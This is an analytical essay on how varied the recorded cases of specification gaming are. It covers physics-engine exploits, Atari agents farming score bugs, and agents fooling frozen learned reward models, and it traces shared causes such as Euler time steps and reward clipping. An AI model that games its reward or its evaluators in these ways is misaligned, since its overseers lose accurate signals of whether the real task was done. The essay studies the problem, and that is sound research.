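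The index is fairly stable when the doubtful rows are reclassified. It would fall from 3.8 to 3.2 if five of them joined the poor-score group: Impossible superposition, Qbert (cliff), Text generator, Montezuma's Revenge (key) and Program repair (files). It would rise to 4.5 if five others left that group instead: Block moving, CycleGAN steganography, Eurisko (authorship), Gripper and Roomba.

The choice of categories matters much more. Dharna and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gaming, one involving a flawed reward and the other a flawed environment. With only these two categories, the rows divide almost evenly and the index is 2.0. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in a simulator exploit is a false assumption by the designer, and that a designer in the real world could make the same kind of mistake about traffic software with an undiscovered security hole. By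 that reasoning, physics errors, other bugs, leaks and hardware quirks could form a single group of mistaken assumptions, which would leave three groups and an index of 2.5.

Finer categories raise the index. Physics errors can be split into numerical errors, faulty collisions and missing physical laws. Poor scores can be split into rewards for partial progress, measurements of how objects or bodies move, points and rules in games, missing penalties, and measures of a program's output. Splitting the other groups the same way gives 16 categories and an index of about 11. There is no natural place to stop, and a separate category for every row would give an index of 62.

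An index based on six categories can't exceed 6, so the difference between 43.7 projects and 3.8 kinds of flaw is less dramatic than it looks. But even with 16 categories, the list has about a quarter as much variety in its flaws as in its projects.

The smaller groups also have less support than you would expect from their labels. Both hardware cases came from work at the University of Sussex, and Lehman and colleagues present the logic gate case as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. Five of the eight cases of fooled evaluators or learned models come from the two overlapping studies of human feedback. The ten physics errors have a broader base because they come from nine projects.

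Five of the six kinds of flaw had appeared by 2001, starting with Eurisko's exploitation of a poor score in the early 1980s. The sixth, fooled evaluators and learned models, first appears in rows from 2017. A later version of the list, on a page headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, omits the mushroom and Roomba cases and adds nine others, six of them about language models. Going by that page's descriptions of what went wrong, eight of the additions have poor objectives and one has a fooled evaluator. None requires a new category, and the index falls to 3.3. The categories are broad, however, so the additions could still include new loopholes.

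### What the two answers support

The number of projects matters most for the claim that gaming occurs across many kinds of system. Someone who rejects that claim has to explain roughly fifty separate failures, or roughly thirty if shared authors count heavily against independence. No single platform or laboratory accounts for more than a fifth of the rows. Removing every row that involves an emulated console game, MuJoCo, OpenAI or DeepMind leaves 39 rows from 35 projects, which still include all six kinds of flaw. One or two of those rows may also have used MuJoCo, but removing them would make little difference. A larger concern is that 14 of the 39 came through the Lehman collection, a higher share than in the full list.

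The failures on the list have much less varied sources than its length suggests, which matters for the claim that gaming takes many different forms. In the largest group, which makes up 42% of the rows, the designer's score left out something that mattered. A better general method for writing scores could help with many of these cases at once.

This only partly undermines Krakovna's argument that designers can't keep up by closing loopholes one at a time. Two exploits can belong to the same category and still need separate repairs. Correcting the collision code in Sims's simulator, for example, would not have fixed the bug in the Torque game engine that let robots walk up walls. And when the physicists working on the carbon problem changed their model to stop atoms from occupying the same point, the algorithm found low-energy results that violated a different physical law. The number of repairs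 is therefore much closer to the number of projects than to the number of categories. The list is better evidence for Krakovna's view that individual patches are a losing strategy than for the idea that the underlying kinds of mistake are endlessly varied.

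## Do the physics-simulator cases share one cause?

The ten physics errors on the master list come from more than one bug. They occurred in as many as eight different simulators, and each seems to have needed its own repair. But most of these simulators had similar weak points, because their programmers took similar shortcuts to make the calculations fast enough. Counting simulators therefore overstates how independent the cases are.

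### How a physics engine can create energy

A physics engine simulates motion in discrete steps, often of a few milliseconds, rather than continuously. In each step, it adds up the forces on each body, uses them to update the body's velocity, and uses the velocity to update its position. The simplest way of doing this, the Euler method, treats forces and velocities as constant for the whole step. The engine also checks for bodies that overlap, which solid objects can't do, and applies contact forces to push them apart.

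Some overlap is hard to avoid, because a body can be above the floor at the end of one step and inside it at the end of the next. Suppose a 1 kg ball is 1 cm above the floor and moving down at 2 m/s. The engine uses 20-millisecond steps and pushes an overlapping body upwards with a force of 10,000 newtons per metre of overlap. We can ignore gravity, which makes little difference over such a short time.

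- In the first step the ball travels 4 cm, which leaves it 3 cm inside the floor.
- In the second step the engine calculates an upward force of 300 newtons and applies it for the full 20 milliseconds. The ball's velocity changes by 6 m/s, from 2 m/s downwards to 4 m/s upwards.

The ball's kinetic energy (½mv²) has risen from 2 joules to 8. A real spring of the same stiffness would have stopped the ball after 2 cm and sent it back at 2 m/s. With steps of 1 millisecond, the simulated ball would also leave at almost exactly 2 m/s, so the error comes from the step length, not the contact rule. If an optimizer is selecting for speed or height, any movement that repeats this error will score well.

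Physics engines separate overlapping bodies in different ways. As Zhou, Wu and colleagues explain in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), PhysX removes an overlap within a single step, up to a maximum speed that users can set. MuJoCo corrects it more gently, over several steps. Removing a 21.5 mm overlap in one 4-millisecond step requires moving the body at 5.4 m/s.

Computers also store numbers with limited range and precision. A 16-bit counter, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to zero. Programmers call this overflow, and it can make a simulator record a very large force as zero.

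### What the optimizers exploited

The closest match to the bouncing ball is a 2013 project by Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used short time steps for bodies with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable, and longer steps for bodies with few. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells. The steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground between them, and the force that pushed them out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers had to increase the damping, set a minimum body size and change how the simulator chose its steps.

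Karl Sims's creatures exploited two separate flaws in his physics simulator in 1994. Some creatures evolved for swimming twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator used the Euler method, whose errors build up when motion is fast, and these errors propelled the creatures through the water without any collision. Creatures evolved for jumping touched the corners of two body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air.

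In 2019 the YouTube programmer Code Bullet trained a walking figure in the two-dimensional engine Box2D, and it learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the sliding to "phantom forces" that arose when one leg passed into the other. Two other cases probably also involve faulty collisions. In one, a creature evolved by a genetic algorithm was scored on its average height to get it to cling to the ceiling, but it snapped out of bounds instead. In the other, robots in a video game wiggled up vertical walls.

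Overflow accounts for two cases. In the late 1990s Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller that would stop aircraft landing on a carrier by adjusting the pressure on a braking cable. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They worked by creating forces so large that the calculation overflowed and sometimes returned zero, which earned a perfect score because zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. In 2021 a program that controlled MuJoCo's Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, pursued forward speed until the runner spun wildly and caused an overflow error. The list's one-sentence description doesn't identify the calculation that overflowed, so the resemblance to Feldt's case may be superficial.

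The hide-and-seek agents are harder to classify. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams in a MuJoCo environment with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and seekers scored otherwise. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But about 380 million games into training, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter.

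This box surfing was possible because the designers' movement rule let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground. If an agent did this while holding the box beneath it, the box moved too. A real person can't slide a box along by standing on it and pulling, but in MuJoCo this movement followed from the designers' rule, not from an error in the simulator.

The same row of the master list includes quite different tricks. Hiders exploited the contact physics to get rid of ramps, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Other hiders picked up a box and kept running, which the reward allowed until a penalty was added for leaving the play area. The row therefore combines a questionable movement rule, some contact errors and a flawed reward.

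| Case | Simulator | Main type of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twitching creatures | Sims's simulator | Numerical |
| Clapping creatures | Sims's simulator | Collision |
| Soft robots | Soft-body simulator | Collision |
| Walker with hooked legs | Box2D | Collision |
| Ceiling creature | Unnamed engine | Collision |
| Wall-climbing robots | Torque | Collision |
| Hide-and-seek | MuJoCo | Collision, plus the movement rule |
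| Spinning Half Cheetah | MuJoCo | Numerical |
| Aircraft landing | Feldt's simulation | Numerical |
| Carbon atoms in one place | Physicists' energy model | Missing physical law |

The ten cases have a diversity index of about 7.1 when grouped by simulator, but only 2.2 when grouped by type of error, or 2.4 if the soft-robot case counts as a numerical error because of its long time steps. Part of that gap comes from using only three types of error. Still, six of the ten cases depend mainly on how software handles contact.

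### Shared code and shared approximations

Shared code explains very little of this pattern. Only two simulators appear twice in the table, and the two exploits in each were unrelated. Correcting Sims's collision code would not have stopped the twitching, and fixing the cheetah's overflow would not have kept the ramps in the play area.

Shared methods explain more. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compared five engines on the same models: Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. Different programmers built the engines for different purposes, mostly games, but all five handled contact by updating velocities step by step with a form of Euler integration, whose accumulated error grows in proportion to the step length. Many engines also had their origins in an older one called MathEngine, "in terms of methodology if not code".

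In the hardest test, a simulated robot hand had to keep hold of a capsule while the arm swung around. Erez and colleagues looked for the longest time step at which the hand kept its grip in each engine.

| Engine | Longest step at which the hand kept its grip |
| --- | --- |
| Bullet | 1/32 millisecond |
| ODE | 1/4 millisecond |
| PhysX | 2 milliseconds |
| MuJoCo | 16 milliseconds |

The best figure is 512 times the worst. Erez and colleagues disclosed that they had developed MuJoCo, and they chose tests relevant to robotics, the purpose for which they had designed it. MuJoCo was the slowest of the five engines at simulating a pile of loose capsules. The result that matters here doesn't depend on which engine did best. In all four engines, the grip on the capsule held when the steps were short enough and failed when they were too long. The engines share this weakness, but it appears at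 very different step lengths.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they placed a simulated can in a basket in 300 slightly different positions. With the settings of a popular robot benchmark, PhysX threw the can out from 91% of the positions. MuJoCo threw it out from 5%, but this rose to 42% when the researchers made it correct overlaps more quickly. PhysX stopped throwing the can out when they set a limit of 0.1 m/s on how fast it could separate bodies. Much of the difference between the engines therefore comes from their settings, and users often have a reason to choose the riskier ones, since longer time steps make training faster.

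The same study gives an example of a strong shared source. PhysX wrongly reported that the can and the basket overlapped. A fixed threshold in its collision detection made it mishandle the small pieces that formed the basket's thin wall, so it reported an overlap of about 2 cm between pieces that were typically 15 mm apart. That threshold caused failures on several tasks, both for two different robot-control programs and for the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations. With a smaller threshold, one program's successes on five tasks rose from 89 out of 100 to 98. Neither program was gaming anything, since the flying cans mostly counted against the programs. But if the master list's physics cases had a source like this, one repair would have removed a group of them, and nothing in their descriptions suggests that it would have.

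### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

Engines can also fail in similar ways because their programmers independently made the same mistakes. Software engineers studied this in the 1980s because some safety-critical systems relied on such shared mistakes being rare. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, a majority will fail on only about three inputs in a million.

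In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

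Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect only about 126 such tests if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Anyone who has written a physics engine would recognize some of the causes. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when the computer keeps a limited number of digits. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults affected two or more programs, and programs from the two universities had faults in common.

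Still, the programs usually failed on different tests. Based on the published counts, at least one program failed on about 16,500 tests, and on 92% of those tests only one program failed, although a single weak program accounted for half of all the failures. Having different people write the programs made their failures considerably more independent, but much less so than the usual reliability calculations assumed.

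Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. The programs in the experiment were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Critics led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA study of 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured had reached the same conclusion as theirs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later argued that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to prevent such coincidences.

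The reply also reports that many of the programs that failed together had quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. They failed together because certain inputs were difficult for each of them. Physics engines have difficult inputs too, such as very fast motion, deep overlaps, thin walls and enormous forces. Ordinary use seldom reaches these inputs, but an optimizer that tries millions of movements will reach many of them. Engines that share no code are therefore likely to fail on similar inputs.

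Feldt's aircraft case came from an attempt to evolve many different versions of a program that would fail independently. But he tested them all in one simulator, so every version could exploit the same overflow.

### Robot training in 2025 and 2026

Engineers now train many robots in simulation before running them on hardware, and they treat simulator exploits as a routine nuisance. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, reports that policies (the programs that choose a robot's movements) frequently exploit physics that exists only in the simulator, typically unrealistic friction. The resulting grasps fail on a real hand. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), some policies that learned to operate objects with hinges and sliding parts succeeded even though the objects moved in physically implausible ways.

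These reports suggest that the problem is widespread, but they use words like "frequently" rather than giving a rate. Researchers presenting a remedy also have a reason to stress the problem it solves.

The remedies offer some evidence on whether these cases are independent. *ConCent* (2026) starts from one demonstration by a real robot, works out which contacts took place, and uses them as a reference so that training can't rely on contacts that never happen in reality. *PolySim* (2025) trains humanoid robots in several simulators at once, because a policy trained in one simulator picks up that simulator's biases. This can work only if the simulators' errors differ at least partly, so that an exploit that works in one engine earns less reward when the policy also has to perform in the others. *PolySim* reports better generalization, which is some evidence that the errors differ. But joint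 training doesn't protect against an error that all the simulators share.

Robotics researchers also now rely on fewer physics engines. Sims and Feldt each used a simulator of their own, while the five robot benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues audited all run on either PhysX or MuJoCo. The experiments with hinged objects used Isaac Lab, which also runs on PhysX. If people add cases from this work to the lists, the new entries will probably share more code than the old ones.

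Some simulators are learned from data and contain no hand-written contact rules. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks that had learned to predict a four-legged robot's movements from 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which included a fall. Policies trained inside these networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes predicted by the networks, but in all 80 episodes when tested in physics. The policies had moved into situations far from any in the recordings, where the networks' errors favoured them. The cause was a gap in the data rather than long time steps or a faulty contact rule, so the case is more like those in which an agent exploits errors in a learned model of the reward.

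### Are these cases only evidence about simulators?

Krakovna and colleagues anticipated in 2020 the objection that the physics cases show only that simulators have bugs, since the real world has no collision code for a robot to exploit by clapping. They argued that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption, which could just as well be about the security of traffic software. Such assumptions usually concern details nobody thought of, and they expect more of them as tasks become too complicated for a designer to consider every detail.

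Box surfing supports this reply better than Code Bullet's walker, the case they used. The walker depended on an error in how Box2D treated overlapping legs, so a better engine might have prevented it. Even a perfect engine would not have prevented box surfing, because the mistake was in the designers' rule for movement.

The evidence from robotics is more mixed. A policy that exploits unrealistic friction in a simulator loses that loophole when it moves to a real hand, as the sceptic predicted. The robot then can't hold anything, so the exploit does practical harm, but the robot isn't gaming the physical world. The traffic example would be gaming in a deployed system, but it is hypothetical, so it shows only that the same kind of mistake could matter outside a simulator.

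The reply supports the relevance of the physics cases more than their independence. Looking at assumptions instead of bugs does restore some independence, because the assumptions were different. Cheney's group didn't expect body size to become a way of making the simulation less accurate, Feldt didn't expect forces too large for his program to store, and Baker's group didn't expect agents to push themselves along in mid-air. Different people made these mistakes over more than twenty years, and no shared code caused them.

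However, all of them were assumptions about simulated physics, and because simulators approximate physics, some assumption is very likely to be false. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 30% of simulators were defective, and exploits in five independent ones gave a likelihood ratio of 412. If shared approximations leave exploitable errors in 90% of simulators, the ratio is only 1/0.9⁵, or about 1.7. A reader who initially gave the general claim a 10% chance would end at about 16%, not 98%. Even five completely independent cases could therefore provide little evidence about what optimizers do outside simulated physics, because anyone who knew how physics engines work would have expected them anyway.

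The physics cases are much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that optimizers find errors in simulators without help, and often before the designers do. Both evolution and reinforcement learning have found such errors, in software from the early 1990s and in modern engines. Other complicated software also has unnoticed errors, so a sceptic who accepts this claim still has to explain why optimizers would be less likely to exploit them there.

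## What do the Atari cases have in common?

The eleven Atari cases on Krakovna's master list come from eight projects, at least six of which used the same software, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). Seven of the cases depend on the ALE's convention of treating a game's score as the goal. In the other four, agents exploited errors in a learned model of the reward, which could have happened on any platform. No known fault in the ALE software explains the cases.

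### The score as reward

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) is a platform built on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977. An agent receives the picture on the screen and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The reward at each step is usually the change in the score since the previous frame. An agent that raises the score from 300 to 350 by shooting an enemy receives 50, but it receives nothing for finding the exit to the next level if the score stays the same.

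Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test whether one program could learn many different tasks. They needed tasks made by an independent party, because researchers who design their own tests may favour their own algorithms. Atari games met this requirement, and the emulator could run them up to 100 times faster than the console. Interest grew quickly after DeepMind's Deep Q-Network learned to play many of the games at a human level in 2015. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) reports that the ALE had 2,295 citations by March 2022, compared with 1,275 for four rival benchmarks combined.

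The score's weakness as a goal was clear from the first ALE experiments, where the best policy for *Tennis*, *Double Dunk* and *Journey Escape* was to refuse to play, which avoided losing points. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues warned that agents could maximize some scores by looping through small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal. They kept the score as their measure because everyone else used it.

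| Game | What the agent did | What it exploited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Q\*bert* | Triggered a bug worth almost a million points | Bug |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Stayed in the treasure room collecting gems | Bug |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Used a key that had reappeared | Bug, or an intended feature |
| *Q\*bert* | Lured an enemy off a cliff to earn extra lives | Score |
| *Elevator Action* | Killed the first enemy over and over | Score |
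| *Road Runner* | Died on purpose to replay part of level 1 | Score |
| *Video Pinball* | Nudged the table so that the ball kept crossing a switch | Score |
| *Hero* | Narrowly missed a spider | Learned reward |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Seemed about to grab a key | Learned reward |
| *Private Eye* | Seemed about to capture a suspect | Learned reward |
| *Pong* | Hit the ball back and forth endlessly | Learned reward |

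The earlier count classed the *Q\*bert* cliff case as a software bug, as Lehman and colleagues do. The table does not, because the researchers who found the exploit describe no bug in it. With this change, the eleven cases divide almost evenly between the three groups, with a diversity index of about 3, even though they very probably all ran on one platform.

### Two exploits in one *Q\*bert* study

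In *Q\*bert* the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. Both cases come from *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), which tested whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could match a newer one from OpenAI on eight Atari games.

1. Start with a neural network whose 1.7 million parameters have random values.
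2. Make 798 copies, add different random noise to each, and have every copy play one game.
3. Take the 50 copies with the highest scores and average their parameters, giving more weight to the better ones.
4. Repeat from the second step, using the average as the new starting point.

The researchers trained three networks per game with each method, running each one on 400 processors for ten hours. They then tested each network in 30 games, making it wait up to 30 steps before playing to vary the start.

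On *Q\*bert*, the three networks trained with the older method averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. Those trained with OpenAI's method averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300. The network with the highest average exploited a bug. After completing the first level, it jumped around seemingly at random, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million while the game stayed on the same level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. This happened in only 8 of the network's 30 test games, and it scored poorly in the rest. After about a fifth of the training time, none of the three networks had averaged more than 8,000, so a shorter experiment would probably have missed the bug.

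The master list's row therefore represents one of the six *Q\*bert* networks in the main comparison, and that network succeeded about a quarter of the time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues give no such count for the cliff exploit. There, the agent stopped trying to complete the level, waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points to replace the lost life, and the agent repeated the sequence.

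These two cases share a team, an algorithm, a game and a platform. But they are different failures, because fixing the bug with the blinking platforms would not have stopped the agent from luring enemies off the cliff. The shared background does make it more likely that one study would report both.

### Other bugs in the games

A more powerful search found the *Montezuma's Revenge* treasure room bug far more reliably. In this bug, a particular sequence of actions prevents the game from moving the player to the next level, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that remembers promising positions in a game, returns to them and explores from there. The algorithm completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those 57 its highest-scoring route used the bug. The researchers discarded these routes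 before training their final agents.

The 51 runs are excellent evidence that this algorithm finds this bug, but they provide little evidence about other games, just as five exploits in one simulator provide little evidence about other simulators. It therefore makes sense that the runs share one row in the master list.

The reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge is probably not a bug. Salimans and Chen trained an agent from a recording of one human game, and it exceeded the recording's score of 71,500. They report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) that the agent also used a key that reappeared after enough time had passed, which they call a feature of the game they hadn't known about. The master list describes it as a flaw in the emulator but notes that it may be intentional.

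*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a new *Montezuma's Revenge* bug involving the same key. If an agent carrying the key jumps from a rope towards a platform where a skull rolls back and forth, the game takes the key and gives a reward when the agent touches the platform. The agent can then fetch the key again and repeat this forever. The bug had remained undocumented even though researchers had been running agents on the game since at least 2012 and Atari cartridges typically held only a few kilobytes of code. This supports Krakovna's view that designers can't count on finding every loophole in advance.

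The ALE itself also has faults, some of which affect several games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that an agent receives a reward of minus one million when its score passes a million in *Asterix*, *Defender* or *Video Pinball*. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports the same fault in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and another that stops an agent on its last life from reaching the next level. The first fault could have filled the master list with near-duplicates if the reward had been positive, but because it is negative, agents gain nothing by triggering it.

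### When points and progress diverge

The *Elevator Action* case is a weaker example of specification gaming than its row suggests. Toromanoff and colleagues trained agents on 61 games and found that in five of them (*Bank Heist*, *Elevator Action*, *Kangaroo*, *Krull* and *Tutankham*) the agent settled into a loop that gave a small, steady reward. In *Bank Heist*, bonuses returned whenever the agent changed level, so it collected the same one repeatedly until time ran out, and it did not achieve a good score. Toromanoff and colleagues present these loops as failures to find a better strategy, and Krakovna's list is meant to exclude solutions that are merely poor.

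The loops make more sense given the reward the agents actually received. Many Atari researchers clip rewards, replacing every gain with +1 and every loss with −1, so that one learning program can handle games with very different scores. With clipping, ten small bonuses are worth ten times as much as one huge one. In *Bowling*, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, because the game gave a single reward of 300 for a perfect series of strikes, which clipping reduced to 1. *Bowling* is a clearer case of gaming than *Elevator Action*, but it isn't in the stored copy of the master list.

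Reward clipping is a separate shared source, since it can produce similar behaviour in many games and laboratories. It can't explain the *Q\*bert* exploits, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't clip their rewards.

In *Road Runner*, the game's own scoring rewards the exploit. According to the master list, the agent dies on purpose just before reaching level 2 because it would lose there. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) give a slightly different explanation. Dying at exactly the right moment makes the game repeat part of level 1, which earns more points than level 2. They also note that earlier work had already found the exploit, so they did not discover it independently.

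*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a pinball agent that moved the ball close to a valuable switch without using the flippers, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled over the switch repeatedly without causing a tilt. Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on what one thinks the game is for. Scoring points is the whole aim of pinball, the game allows nudging, and a human player who discovered the technique might be proud of it.

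### How agents fooled learned rewards

In the last four cases, agents trained without seeing the game's score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a rule for it. They showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict a reward for each moment, so that the preferred clips had higher totals. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the basic formula for the probability that a person will prefer the first is

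P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 50% when the two clips have equal total predicted rewards, and 88% when the first clip's total is 2 higher. The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people continue to compare clips of its latest behaviour.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) applied a version of this method to nine games and added recordings of expert play. In most experiments, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per run. To test the finished reward models, the researchers froze one from a successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

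The frozen reward models rewarded actions that looked like the start of a success. In *Hero* the agent earned reward for shots that barely missed a spider, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* for seeming to reach for a key that it never took. Ibarz and colleagues attribute such exploits to imprecise reward timing. The comparisons depend only on the total reward over a 25-step clip, so a model can place a reward slightly too early and still predict them correctly. For example, if a model rewards the last step towards a key instead of taking the key, the total is still right in every clip where the agent goes on to take it. But the agent can then keep stepping forward, collecting the predicted reward and stepping back indefinitely.

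While comparisons continued, the annotator could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation. In the *Pong* case, Christiano and colleagues similarly stopped updating the reward model with comparisons of the agent's new behaviour. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. All four cases come from experiments that removed this safeguard, so they are better evidence about fixed reward models than about the method as its designers intended it.

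The ALE supplied the games but did not cause the flaw. The master list also describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker and was rewarded by a classifier trained on pictures of success. The arm moved in a peculiar way that the classifier had not learned to reject, and the classifier gave a 100% probability of success even though the task was not done. Something similar is likely in any environment where an agent trains long enough against an imperfect model that nobody corrects.

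The four cases share a method and some of the people. Jan Leike, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and Miljan Martic worked on both studies or helped with them, and Ibarz and colleagues based their reward model on the earlier design. Even so, the difference between the games mattered more than their shared platform. Freezing the model caused a severe drop in only three of the nine games, the three that the researchers had added because they are hard to explore. The other six had appeared in earlier work.

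### What the games share

Five of the seven exploits that didn't involve a learned reward look quite different, but all five depended on the convention of rewarding agents for their score. If the ALE had rewarded agents only for completing levels, they would have gained nothing by staying in the treasure room, setting off the blinking platforms, luring enemies off a cliff, killing the same enemy repeatedly or replaying part of level 1. But most games would also have been much harder to learn, because an agent that starts with random movements may never complete a level and so never receive a reward.

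The games also come from one industry and period. Their designers made them for people. The games have enemies and treasures that return, award extra lives for points, and often have no real ending. These features are harmless when players get bored with repetition and want to see the next level, but an agent trained only to maximize points can score indefinitely from anything that returns. The *CoastRunners* racing boat, which did not run on the ALE, exploited the same feature by circling back to the same targets.

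Researchers' choice of games adds another kind of dependence. Bellemare and colleagues drew 50 test games at random from 123 that met their conditions, but later researchers often tested only a few games and tended to pick those that others had used. Aitchison and colleagues list six such selections, and every one includes *Q\*bert* or *Montezuma's Revenge*. These two games account for five of the eleven cases, which may reflect how often researchers study them more than how easy they are to exploit.

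### How closely results on different games agree

Nobody has measured how exploits in different Atari games are correlated, but Aitchison and colleagues have studied how scores are. They gathered published results for 62 algorithms, each tested on at least 40 of the 57 standard games, and looked for small sets of games that could represent the full set. Five games were enough to estimate an algorithm's median score across all 57 to within about 10%. Those five explained 71.5% of the variation in log scores across the full set, and ten games explained 80%.

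Using more games did not always improve the prediction. *Name This Game* alone predicted the median with an error of about 27%, compared with about 39% for seven games that DeepMind had used in an early paper. The two most similar games were *Alien* and *Ms. Pacman*, which have almost the same rules and differ mainly in their graphics. However, the five games did not predict results well on games that are hard to explore, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Fifty-seven games on one platform therefore provide more than one separate test of an algorithm, but far fewer than 57.

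These figures don't measure the correlation between cases of specification gaming. Scores rise together largely because a better learning algorithm does better at most games, whether or not the games share a flaw. *Q\*bert* is one of the five games that best represent the whole set, but knowing that its platforms can blink and award a million points wouldn't help anyone find a bug in *Alien*.

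## Do common habits of reward design explain the repetition?

Three habits of reward design explain much of the repetition. In 13 of the 26 rows attributed to a poor score in the earlier count, the designer rewarded an event that the agent could repeat, measured success by a single height or distance, or let the agent lose fewer points by pausing or dying than by playing on.

| Habit | Rows of the master list |
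| --- | --- |
| Paying for a repeatable event | Bicycle, Boat race, Overkill, Pinball nudging, Road Runner, Soccer |
| Measuring one height or distance | Evolved creatures (falling and pole vaulting), Lego stacking, Long legs |
| Making it cheap to pause, pass or die | Dying to Teleport, Go pass, Tetris pass |

These rows come from 12 projects on about ten platforms. Their diversity index is about 8 by platform but only 2.8 by habit. The index by habit can't exceed 3, because there are only three habits. Some of the assignments are also debatable, and Road Runner, for example, would fit the last group too. But people who shared no software clearly made similar choices.

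### Paying for an event that can happen again

The best-known example is the racing boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat raced in *CoastRunners*, a web game that some later accounts wrongly place on the Atari. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

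A simulated bicycle did something similar in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of every lap earned a reward. Some retellings put the circles in a different place. In *Specification Gaming Examples* the bicycle circles the goal, and in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) it rides in small circles near the goal.

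The soccer robot earned a reward for touching the ball, so it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover also collected rewards for the same event repeatedly.

The habit also appears in a much harder task, the 1987 dungeon game NetHack. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition instead stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. The game's score, which agents commonly train on, rewards killing monsters and collecting gold as well as going deeper.

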